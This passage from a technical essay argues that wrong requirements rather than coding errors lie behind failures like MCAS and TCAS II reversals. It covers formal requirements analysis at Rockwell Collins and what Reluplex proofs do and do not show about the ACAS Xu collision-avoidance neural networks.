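On both flights, MCAS acted on false readings from the captain's sensor, which were about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor's on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air crew countered more than twenty nose-down commands in about six minutes, but didn't fully counter the last few. The NTSB's account contains no sign of a coding error. If an engineer had formally specified the activation rule and proved that the code obeyed it, the proof would probably have been valid on both flights.

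The rule was unsafe because of Boeing's assumptions about pilots. In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major". The tolerable rate for a major failure condition is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times the rate for a catastrophic one. To justify this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, correct it at once, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

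Boeing tested the rating with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the stabilizer, not a fault that would cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but according to the NTSB even their response did not match Boeing's assumptions.

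Indonesia's investigators similarly found in their final report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, that the assumptions about the crew's response had "turned out to be incorrect". Another passage of the report, quoted by AirInsight, shows how the rating affected later work. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement. After a change in 2016, pilots repeated the simulator evaluation and Boeing kept the rating of "major", which did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

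This case combines two of the faults from the lift example. The assumption that pilots would react quickly and correctly was false, like the assumption that the floor sensor works. Requirements were also missing, as the software did not have to compare the two sensors or stop after repeated activations. When the FAA (2022) reviewed the aircraft's return to service, its list of safety issues began with the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. All of these were part of the design, so code that implemented it correctly would reproduce them.

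The requirements were one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor. They defined a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so the list does not show how much each factor contributed.

### Reversals in TCAS II

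A wrong requirement can also be part of an industry standard, and then every manufacturer that follows the standard builds in the same mistake. TCAS II is the system that warns airliner crews of an imminent collision. If both aircraft carry it, the units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The standards body RTCA publishes the decision logic in detail, and manufacturers implement it.

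Version 7 of the TCAS logic could reverse its instructions during an encounter if they were no longer working, for instance because one crew was not following them. But it could fail to reverse them when both aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within about 100 feet of each other's altitude. In July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were both descending when they collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The 757's crew was following its TCAS instructions, but the Tupolev's crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb.

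Version 7.1, which RTCA published in 2008, monitors whether the aircraft are moving apart as instructed and can reverse the instructions when they are not. Units with the older version behaved as the standard required, but the standard's condition for a reversal was too strict and excluded some encounters that needed one. A manufacturer could have proved that its code matched the published logic exactly, and the code would still have failed to reverse the instructions in those encounters.

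### What the FAA's studies found

Individual cases can show that correct software sometimes contributes to accidents, but not how often requirements are to blame. The FAA has funded two studies of requirements in avionics, and neither gives a percentage.

Lempia and Miller (2009), in *Requirements Engineering Management Findings Report*, reviewed the literature and surveyed practitioners for the FAA. Both worked at Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that later wrote NASA's case studies. Several of the studies they cite found that developers make most of their errors while analysing requirements, and don't find most of these until late in a project. Research on safety-critical systems found that requirements errors were more likely to affect safety than design or implementation errors. A study at the engineering company TRW found that correcting a requirements error cost ten times as much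 during unit testing as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the product was in use.

These results come from many kinds of software projects, so they don't establish a rate for certified aircraft. The TRW figures also measure the cost of an error, not how common it is. The survey of practitioners is closer to the subject. Most respondents recorded requirements in English text, tables and diagrams, and rarely used the best practices from the literature. Lempia and Miller were surprised that people still had many questions about how to write and manage requirements under DO-178B 16 years after it was published.

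In the later study, at Boeing, DeSalvo and Fogarty first searched accident databases, safety records and problem reports for events in which requirements might have played a part. Of seven well-known accidents and incidents, they kept only the 777 incident near Perth. They dropped the others, including the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, mainly because it would have been hard to apply the lessons to digital systems or to get enough data. They also reviewed 46 FAA safety orders about software on Boeing aircraft and selected three. Years before MCAS relied on a single sensor, one of these orders addressed 737s on which a single faulty radio altimeter could make the autothrottle reduce thrust too early during an approach.

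The study then examined eight scenarios in detail, most of them from interviews and internal problem reports. In one, specialists had reviewed and approved the time allowed for a handover between the flight controls and the autopilot, but a flight test with one engine out on an upward-sloping runway showed that the time was too long. In another, the software treated a brief fall in pump speed as a leak because the requirements covered normal operation but not long interruptions of power. Others involved systems that each met their own requirements but could still fail together. For example, one system might accept temperature readings that differ by up to 10 degrees, while a connected system expects it to reject any difference above 1 degree.

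Pilots can break an assumption too. In 1996 and 1997, two MD-11 airliners had upsets after their pilots moved the flight controls without first disconnecting the autopilot. The flight manual told them not to do this, and the designers had assumed that they wouldn't.

One of the eight scenarios involved a coding error, although the requirements were correct. A program counted the flights since the last system test, but a programmer had not set the counter's starting value. Running a system test set the value correctly, but loading new software did not. The supplier's tests missed the error because they happened to include the step that set the counter. This case shows that coding errors can pass software-level verification, but it doesn't contradict Rushby, whose claim is about failures in flight.

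Seven of the study's eight scenarios involve requirements in some way, but the researchers were looking for events in which requirements might have contributed, so this proportion doesn't show how common such problems are. They also tried to measure the frequency of each type of problem. In a questionnaire, they asked ten Boeing specialists, each with more than twenty years' experience, to divide the problems they had seen among ten types, with percentages adding up to 100. The report contains no percentages in reply, only the comment that this was "not the correct way to look at the overall problem".

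The specialists' experience agrees with Rushby's view. According to the report, the industry is generally good at making code match its specification, and when problems occur, flawed requirements are usually the cause. DeSalvo and Fogarty also warn that a failure's combined effect on the aircraft can be catastrophic even when every system responds to it acceptably. They say Boeing did not believe it would have found such problems by simply following ARP 4754A and ARP 4761, and had developed additional analyses of its own. Boeing had an interest in presenting its processes as better than the minimum, but it was also admitting that a company could follow the guidance and miss a catastrophic combination.

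### Why a high share can be a sign of success

Suppose that almost all failures of certified software really do come from requirements. It would be a mistake to conclude that avionics engineers are especially bad at writing them. DO-178B concentrates on checking code against requirements. If the checks work, they remove coding errors and leave most requirements errors where they were, so the share due to requirements goes up. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

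| Stage | Requirements errors | Coding errors | Share due to requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that developers make | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Left after moderate checking | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Left after thorough checking of code | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Left after a complete proof of code | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The last three rows have the same number of requirements errors and differ only in coding errors, so the software becomes safer as the share of requirements errors rises. A high share is no reason to check code less carefully, since the coding errors would come back. It does suggest that a company that already tests thoroughly would gain little safety from proving the same code against the same requirements. In the example, the proof removes one error out of eleven. It may still be worthwhile because it saves money, as Airbus found.

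The selection effect probably doesn't explain everything. The studies that Lempia and Miller cite counted errors by the stage at which developers made them, before most of the checking had taken place, and most already came from requirements analysis. Requirements errors also seem to last longer. A test can catch a coding error, but a test derived from a wrong requirement will pass if the code follows that requirement. To separate these effects for aircraft, a researcher would need to know how many errors of each type developers made, how many each check removed, and how many remained in service. Companies have some of these figures but don't publish them.

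The incident reports may have a second selection effect. A fault that a pilot notices and an engineer corrects rarely leads to a public investigation. Published incidents are more likely to involve unusual combinations, such as a failed sensor followed by a restart, which requirements tend to leave out. In the 777, A330 and 737 MAX cases, software acted on false sensor readings. This pattern is useful to people who review requirements, but a handful of investigated events can't show how common it is among all software faults.

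The record is also mostly about software that engineers had tested and reviewed. Airbus's unit proofs are an exception, but they covered only parts of the software on a few aircraft. So the incidents are not examples of failed proofs, and nobody can use them to compare proved software with tested software. They do support the more limited inference that a proof can't be expected to catch a wrong requirement that survived testing, because both methods take the requirements as given. Engineers may find some mistakes while turning the requirements into formulas, but that benefit comes from writing the property down precisely and doesn't depend on finishing the proof.

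### Whether a requirements fault is a software fault

A statement such as "no crash has been due to software" can be true or false depending on the standard applied to the software, even when people agree on everything that happened in an accident. Under DO-178C, software that meets its requirements has passed verification, and a mistake in the system requirements belongs to the system process. MCAS was a badly designed system with correctly written software by this standard, but the software was imperfect by Rushby's standard of perfection because it contributed to a safety failure.

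The line between requirements and code is also less firm than these labels suggest. A mistake in a low-level requirement is close to a coding error. If it conflicts with a correct high-level requirement, the developers' own verification should have found it. But if the high-level requirement was wrong, all the later steps can be correct. Counting both as "requirements errors" hides the fact that proving the code or the low-level requirements against the high-level ones could catch the first kind.

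Hindsight further increases the number of failures attributed to requirements. After almost any failure, an investigator can write down a requirement that would have prevented it, such as "ignore a failed accelerometer after a restart", and then report that it was missing. If every such case counted, the claim that failures come from requirements would be true by definition. A fairer test is whether the code violated a requirement the developers had written down. By that test, the uninitialised counter is clearly a coding error, MCAS and TCAS II appear to be requirements failures, and the 777 is uncertain because the published account doesn't quote the requirement.

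The MD-11 upsets are harder to attribute to software, because the pilots did something the manual told them not to do. The NTSB's recommendations after those upsets included better warnings in the manuals and a rule requiring the autopilots of new transport aircraft to prevent an upset when a pilot moves the controls. Under such a rule, the software would also have to handle a pilot pulling on the controls with the autopilot engaged.

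## Finding wrong requirements with formal analysis

Proofs about code take the requirements as given, but engineers can apply formal tools to the requirements before anyone writes code. They express the requirements as formulas, build a model of how they expect the system to behave, and use a tool to look for cases where the model violates a formula. When the tool finds one, the requirement, the formula or the model must be wrong, and the engineers have to work out which.

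### Proving the Shalls

In the early 2000s, Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center tried this on a flight guidance system similar to the one in Cofer and Miller's later case studies. *Proving the Shalls*, by Miller, Tribble and colleagues, describes the project. The title refers to the usual form of a requirement, an English sentence containing "shall". The designers made the system about as large and complex as a real product, though it was not one.

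The researchers limited the study to the mode logic, which determines what kind of guidance is active. They first collected shall statements in an ordinary requirements database. Then they used RSML-e, a language descended from the one used for the FAA's official specification of TCAS II, to write an executable model of the behaviour they wanted. The model had 41 input variables, 16 small state machines and 29 outputs, and was about 160 pages long. It took several weeks to write and was the most expensive part of the study. The researchers connected it to a simulated flight deck to see how it behaved. While building the model, they repeatedly corrected the shall statements, some of which were wrong and more of which were badly organised.

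A program then translated the model for NuSMV, a model checker. A few inputs, such as altitude, could take too many values for NuSMV to handle. The researchers replaced each comparison involving one of these inputs, such as whether the aircraft had passed a selected altitude by a certain margin, with a yes-or-no input, and NuSMV checked both possibilities. This made the analysis feasible, but the analysis could no longer detect a wrong margin.

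The researchers translated the shall statements by hand, which took a few minutes for most of them. One statement concerns the flight director, which draws guidance cues on the pilot's display. If the cues on this side of the cockpit are off, they must appear "when the AP is engaged", where AP stands for the autopilot. In computation tree logic, with simplified variable names, the formula is

AG [ (cues off ∧ autopilot off) ⇒ AX (autopilot on ⇒ cues on) ]

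AG means "in every state the system can reach", and AX means "in every possible next state". So if the cues and the autopilot are both off, and the autopilot is on one step later, the cues must be on at that step too.

The formula includes a condition that the sentence lacks, that the autopilot is off to begin with. The English phrase could mean the moment when the pilot engages the autopilot or the whole time it stays engaged. Under the second reading, the pilot could never fly on autopilot with the cues off. The formula covers only the moment of engagement, so the pilot can turn the cues off later. *Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System* (Tribble, Miller and Lempia, 2004), a NASA report on the same project, gives a version of the sentence that includes the extra condition.

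Two people translated each statement independently and compared the results to catch mistakes. The finished set had 281 properties, although Tribble and colleagues also give the number as 293. NuSMV could check all of them in under an hour on a desktop computer of the time.

### Errors in the statements and in the model

One statement required the system to select Heading Select mode, if it was not already selected, when the pilot pressed the heading switch. NuSMV showed that the model could violate this in two ways. Another event could arrive at the same moment and take precedence over the switch, or this copy of the software could be the inactive spare, which ignores the switch. The researchers decided that the statement was wrong, not the model, and added the conditions that this copy must be active and that no higher-priority event may occur at the same time. Engineers already knew that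 only the active copy responds, so Miller and colleagues think adding that condition had little value.

A more serious group of errors was in the model. Two events can arrive in the same processing step, for example if a pilot presses a switch just as the system captures a navigation signal. Some of these combinations left the model with two modes active at once, or with none when one was required. The statements forbidding this were correct, but nobody had specified how the system should handle simultaneous events. The researchers fixed the model by ranking the events and letting higher-ranked events override lower-ranked ones. The system ignores most overridden events, but it cannot safely ignore a captured navigation signal, so it handles that in the first step without a higher-ranked event.

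A model checker can add to a careful review in cases like this, where any of 21 relevant inputs could change in a step, giving about two million combinations of changes. The researchers only had to write simple rules about how many modes may be active, and the tool found the complicated ways of breaking them. It also confirmed that some events could safely share a step, which the researchers say they could never have convinced themselves of without it. However, the ranking was a new design decision, and Tribble and colleagues note that domain experts still have to review its effect on safety.

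The researchers also used a theorem prover to look for behaviour that might confuse pilots. They tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always turns the cues on or off, unless a higher-priority event occurs at the same time. The proof failed, and from the part the prover could not complete, they found that pressing the switch has no effect if the aircraft is flying too fast and the cues are on. They added this exception to the theorem, and the proof then succeeded. The proof could not establish whether the switch ought to work at excessive speed, which people had to judge. The researchers changed only the theorem, so the behaviour stayed as it was.

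By the end of the project they had changed nearly all the original English requirements. Neither publication gives the total number of errors or estimates how many could have endangered an aircraft, so the gain in safety is unknown. Some of the improvement came from writing the model and the formulas, before the tool had checked anything. In *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN*, another study of a Rockwell system, the requirements had too many possible states for an exhaustive search, but a partial search still found subtle errors.

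### Later projects at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins later used model checking on real products and on software for unmanned aircraft. *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (Miller) and *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) report how many errors the engineers found.

| Project | Part analysed | Properties | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCS 5000 | Mode logic for business and regional jets | Not given | 26, of which the model checker found 17 |
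| ADGS-2100 | Software that sends data to the right cockpit display | 563 | 98 |
| CerTA FCS, Phase I | Logic for managing redundant components in an unmanned aircraft | 62 | 12 |
| CerTA FCS, Phase II | Software that computes commands for six control surfaces | Not given | 5 |

One requirement for the ADGS-2100 was to keep as many displays running as the available graphics processors allow. The model checker found a violation in five seconds, according to slides from Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012). The slides give the number of properties as 573. For the FCS 5000, the model checker found 17 errors, and the product's engineers judged that tests and inspections could have missed 13 of them.

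In the first CerTA project, a separate team tested the same software against the same requirements and found no errors. This comparison favours model checking, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the testing was not comprehensive and the two publications give different figures for the time it took. Miller writes that the testers spent almost 50% more time than the model-checking team, while the 2010 article reports that they spent almost half as much.

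The counts are good evidence that model checking finds errors early and that working engineers can use it. They are weaker evidence about wrong requirements, because most of the errors were in early design models and the totals don't separate requirements errors from design errors. Only the first CerTA project gives a breakdown. Of its 12 errors, two led to changes in the requirements, and three arose because the developers had not yet implemented some requirements. Six others were graded for severity, and none was severe enough to affect the safety of flight. The last was redundant. The boundary between requirements and design is also uncertain, since Lempia and Miller found no consensus among engineers about what level of requirements such graphical models represent.

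### Checking a set of requirements

Tools can also look for faults in a set of requirements without any information about the system's purpose. One basic check is whether the requirements are consistent, which here means that they can all be true together in at least one situation. For example, the requirements for a microwave oven are inconsistent if one is that a lamp is always on and another is that the same lamp is always off.

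A set of requirements can pass this check and still be impossible to implement. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, found this when they gave a graduate class an exercise about a microwave oven. Six teams of four students wrote requirements for the software that controls the heating element and the display, then used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six teams succeeded, but only one had written requirements that a programmer could implement.

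One of the other teams required the remaining time to go down whenever the oven was cooking, and to stay the same if the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. No value of the remaining time satisfies both requirements when the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and untouched. The tool's consistency check had missed this because the requirements don't conflict when the keypad is disabled. In the conflicting case the requirements allow no behaviour, so any property holds trivially. Gacek and colleagues warn that engineers trying to complete a proof may even change their requirements into ones that nobody can implement.

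They therefore developed a check for realizability, which asks whether some system could meet the requirements whatever its environment does, as long as the stated assumptions hold. They call a state s viable if

for every allowed input i, there is a next state s′ that satisfies the requirements and is itself viable.

The requirements are realizable if the system can start in a viable state, meaning one from which it need never reach a dead end. Suppose a counter must go down by one at every step and never fall below zero. Starting from 5, it can go down five times, but then it has no permitted next value. In practice, the check looks for runs that obey the requirements up to some point and then get stuck. It can raise a false alarm about a run that a sensible design would avoid, though this had not happened in the case studies.

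*Proving the Shalls* did not need a separate realizability check. The executable model produced an output for every combination of inputs, and all 281 properties held for it, so at least one system could satisfy them all.

A property can also hold for the wrong reason. Take the rule that the oven door is closed whenever the oven is cooking:

AG (cooking ⇒ door closed)

A property about what an oven does while cooking holds vacuously for an oven that never cooks, because its condition never arises. Tribble and colleagues warn of the same danger in the flight guidance system. One of their properties was that the cues are on whenever the pilot has manually selected a lateral mode, which controls the aircraft's direction. If a mistake in the definition of "manually selected" made that condition always false, the proof would succeed without showing anything about the cues. To check for vacuity,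 an engineer can use the tool to search for an example in which the condition is true. If there is none, either the model or the condition probably contains a mistake.

Requirements are complete in the narrow sense, familiar from DO-333, if they specify every output for every input. RSML-e enforces this. In the broader sense, completeness means that the list of properties covers everything that matters. Miller, Whalen and Cofer wrote in 2010 that no criterion for this seemed to exist. In their experience, checking a few properties finds errors, and checking more finds more.

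Engineers can partly measure this broader completeness by deliberate mutation. They make a small change to a model that satisfies all its properties, such as deleting a condition, and run the checks again. If a property now fails, the list of properties covers that part of the behaviour, but if they all still hold, the list may have a gap.

The oven in *Software Model Checking Takes Off* stops cooking if someone opens the door or presses Clear, and it counts down the remaining time. Suppose the only property is that opening the door stops the cooking. If an engineer changes the model so that it no longer does, the property fails. But the property still holds if the engineer instead disables the Clear button, or removes the countdown so that the oven cooks indefinitely. Each of these last two results points to a missing requirement. Someone still has to review such results, because some changes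 to a model don't matter.

Rockwell Collins used a similar idea in 1993 and 1994 to test a proof of the microcode in the AAMP5 processor. The company planted two subtle errors in the microcode before sending it to SRI International, whose researchers were working on the proof. Miller reports that the proofs exposed both. Two errors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but catching them shows that the properties were strong enough to rule out at least some realistic mistakes. The engineers had also found two genuine errors just by writing the specification, because doing so exposed ambiguities in the informal description.

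### Hazards that nobody wrote down

All of these checks compare written statements with one another or with a model, so they cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from both the statements and the model. Structural coverage has the same limit. For example, mutation can reveal that no property covers the Clear button only because the model includes that button.

In the flight guidance study, Tribble and colleagues started from hazards, such as displaying the wrong mode to the pilot, and worked backwards to find what could cause them. They identified 23 basic events that could lead to the four major hazards, then set aside 16 as outside the software. These included errors in the system's inputs, which could contribute to all four hazards. Setting them aside was reasonable for a study of mode logic, and they note that on a real project the system-level analysis would cover these events. But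 false inputs set off the 777, A330 and 737 MAX events, so the formal part of the study left out the kind of failure that has caused some of the worst trouble in service.

Formal analysis could plausibly have helped with the 777. It is easy to write the property that the unit must never use a failed accelerometer. If the model had included restarts, the tool could have found the sequence of a failure, a restart and a second failure even if nobody had thought of it. Miller reports that the errors found in the first CerTA project tended to involve such combinations, which are very difficult to find by testing.

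The 737 MAX is a harder case because a rule that pushes the nose down when a single sensor reads high is consistent and realizable, and its condition does arise. To find the danger, the engineers would have had to check a property such as "one faulty sensor must not cause repeated nose-down commands", and the model checker would then have produced a counterexample. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with an unwanted command, and a model in which pilots always did so would have supported its assessment. Lempia and Miller describe assumptions about the environment as an often overlooked part of requirements, and identifying them is one of their eleven recommended practices.

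A misunderstanding that everyone shares also passes every check. In *Proving the Shalls*, the same team produced the statements, the model and the formulas. If the whole team had misunderstood what pilots need, all three would still have been consistent. Having two people translate each statement helps catch slips in the formulas, but not errors in the statement itself, because both people start from the same sentence.

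A successful proof can leave even an ordinary mismatch between an English requirement and its formula undetected. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) examines a system with four flight control computers that NASA designed for a simulated transport aircraft. One English requirement is that the number of computers with a failed output component can only go down. In the formula, the number of valid signals can only go down, so the number of failures can only go up. The mistake is probably in the English, since another formula keeps a failed signal in the failed state. The tool proved the formula, and only a reader who compared it with the English would notice that the two are opposites.

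Other requirements in that project had no exact formal equivalent. One was that the aircraft keep a certain level of handling quality on the Cooper-Harper scale after any single failure. The scale is a subjective measure of how easily a pilot can fly the aircraft, so no formula can express it directly. Backes and colleagues replaced this requirement with two precise properties: the one about the number of valid signals, and another that the average of the four signals sent to an actuator stays within fixed limits. The tool proved both in seven seconds. The researchers present these properties as necessary for good handling but don't claim they are sufficient. A control system could keep the average within its limits and still swing from one limit to the other at every step, which would make the aircraft very hard to fly.

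## What has been proved about collision-avoidance neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks also have to choose precise properties to stand for a broader aim, and they can't tell what a network does by reading its weights. Their standard example is a set of prototype networks for ACAS Xu. The best-known proofs about these networks appeared in 2017, and researchers still use the same networks and properties to compare tools.

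### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems planned to succeed TCAS. Its designers use an optimisation procedure to compute a large table in advance. For each of many possible encounters, the table gives every available advisory a score that weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an unnecessary alert. In flight, the system finds the nearest entry and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

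Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put the size of the table at over 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Developers therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table, and later replaced it with 45 smaller networks that run faster. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB. An encounter has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
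| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft, the intruder, in feet |
| θ | Direction to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| ψ | The intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, in seconds |
| a_prev | The previous advisory |

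The developers chose nine values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained one network for each combination of τ and the five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

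Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so the network could still give a wrong advisory for inputs between the tested points.

### How a verifier searches for a violation

Each hidden unit in an ACAS Xu network computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The first two steps are a linear equation, and the last is the function max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU. For verification, the network is therefore a set of linear equations plus 300 constraints of the form y = max(0, x).

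To prove that every input meeting condition P gives an output meeting condition Q, the verifier negates the property and searches for an input x such that

P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false,

where f is the network. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it shows that no such input exists, the property is proved.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate their method on a network with one input and two hidden units, which amounts to

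h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The solver looks for a case where y is at least 0.5. It sets every value to 0 and then repairs one broken constraint at a time. It raises y to 0.5 and also raises h₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. The input to h₁ is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which makes x 0.5 too. The other unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the constraints hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

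If the engineer had asked for y to stay below 2, the solver could have proved it from bounds alone. With x between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, so y can't exceed 1.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, with rules for repairing ReLU constraints. When repeated repairs to one unit fail, the solver splits the problem into two cases, and the unit's constraint is linear in both: the unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. In the worst case, a network with 300 units would require checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. But splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough in practice, because the resulting bounds settled the rest. On eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, none of five general-purpose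 solvers solved more than three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### The properties and the results

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, φ1 to φ10. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the properties came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. Four of them show the range of results:

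| Property | Inputs covered | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | The score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, no answer in time on 4 |
| φ2 | Same as φ1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score | Held on 1 network, failed on 35 |
| φ3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | Held on all 42 networks tested |
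| φ8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | Weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score | Failed on the one network tested |

Of the other six properties, φ4 held on 42 networks, and the solver timed out on φ7. Properties φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 each applied to a single network and held on it. The runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing in total.

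φ3 sounds like a general safety guarantee. In the paper's English version, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise that it is clear of conflict. The formula is far narrower. It covers a 300-foot range of distances, and both aircraft must be flying at nearly 570 knots or more, which is faster than airliners usually cruise. By volume, this is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space. Volume doesn't measure importance, but a slower head-on encounter, or one that starts a mile away, is outside the proof.

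The formula also covers only half of the nearly head-on headings. The angle ψ runs from −π to π, and at both ends the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. The condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes headings slightly to one side of this but leaves out those between −π and −3.10, which are just as close to head-on. A reviewer comparing the English with the formula, as DO-333 requires for avionics requirements, would have reason to object.

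φ3 also requires little of the output. At these speeds and distances the aircraft meet in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. Any of the four turns satisfies the property, including one in the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues studied properties concerning unnecessary turns, inconsistent alerts and strong alerts given too early. They did not set out to prove that the aircraft avoid each other, and later closed-loop analyses of such networks found collisions.

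### Wrong property or wrong network

Property φ2 covers situations where the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and moving at no more than about 36 knots, while the aircraft is flying very fast. It seems obvious that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst of the five options in these situations. Katz and colleagues tested this on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and the solver found violations in 35.

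The paper reports that this was later judged to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was therefore in the property, φ2, and the networks were not changed. The one network that satisfies φ2 is no safer for doing so. In the terms of the lift example, φ2 was too strong, and the failed proof exposed a wrong expectation, much as the model checker did in *Proving the Shalls*. If φ2 had held on all 36 networks, the result would probably have been recorded as a success, and nobody would have had a reason to ask whether the requirement was sensible.

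The explanation accounts for only part of the result. A preference for repeating "weak left" would explain why weak left scores better than clear of conflict, but not why clear of conflict comes last, behind even the right turns. Katz and colleagues give no corrected property that would separate an acceptable reluctance to change from an error in the scores.

The counterexample to φ8 had the opposite outcome. φ8 covers a situation in which the previous advisory was "weak left", the intruder is behind and to the right on nearly the same heading, and vertical separation will last another 100 seconds. The network should advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, the solver found an input for which the network gave neither advisory. The network's advice also differed from the lookup table's, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The developers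 planned to retrain the network.

In both cases, the solver only found an input that violates a formula. People decided that one formula was wrong and that the other had exposed a faulty network. For φ8 they had the table to compare with, but a table can also conflict with what engineers expect. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) encoded the tables exactly, as compact diagrams of yes-or-no decisions, and checked versions of all ten properties on them. φ8 held, which supports the conclusion that the network was at fault. But φ1, φ2, φ5 and φ7 each failed for some previous advisories, and every counterexample was a real entry in the tables. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the operational properties should count as the ground truth.

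Boniol and colleagues' results conflict with the 2017 proofs less than they may appear to. The original φ1 and φ2 are about scores, but the diagrams store only the winning advisory, so their versions of these properties must differ from the originals. The original φ5 and φ7 applied only when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and in that case the tables satisfy both. The failures arose when Boniol and colleagues extended the properties to other previous advisories. A property that is true and sensible in one situation can therefore be false of the reference system itself when applied more widely.

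Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of the states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of those where it was a turn. The tables in this study have ten values of τ, while the networks were trained for nine, so some of the disagreement may come from different versions. The disagreement is still large in the cases that matter most, and the ten properties cover too little of the input space to reveal it. The exact diagrams need less than 3 MB per table, so a neural network isn't the only way to save memory, but the diagrams leave out the scores needed to handle several intruders at once.

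### Local robustness

Engineers could write φ3 because distances, angles and speeds have a physical meaning. Nobody knows how to write a formula for the set of all photographs that show a pedestrian. For such networks, researchers often verify local robustness instead. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate, the network gives x′ the same answer as x.

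This takes only an example and a number, and no knowledge of the task. It also addresses a weakness, since changing an image too slightly for people to notice sometimes changes a network's answer.

Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, input changes of up to 0.1, the largest δ they tried, could not alter the advisory. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it but a change of 0.025 could not. They expect that engineers will have to set an acceptable δ separately for each point. Choosing one also requires knowing how the inputs are scaled. If the whole range of distances, about 60,000 feet, were scaled to 1, then 0.05 would be about 3,000 feet, which is not a small error in a close encounter.

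A robust answer can be wrong. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be robust at every point. A good collision-avoidance network can't be robust everywhere, because its advice has to change somewhere between an intruder on the left and one on the right.

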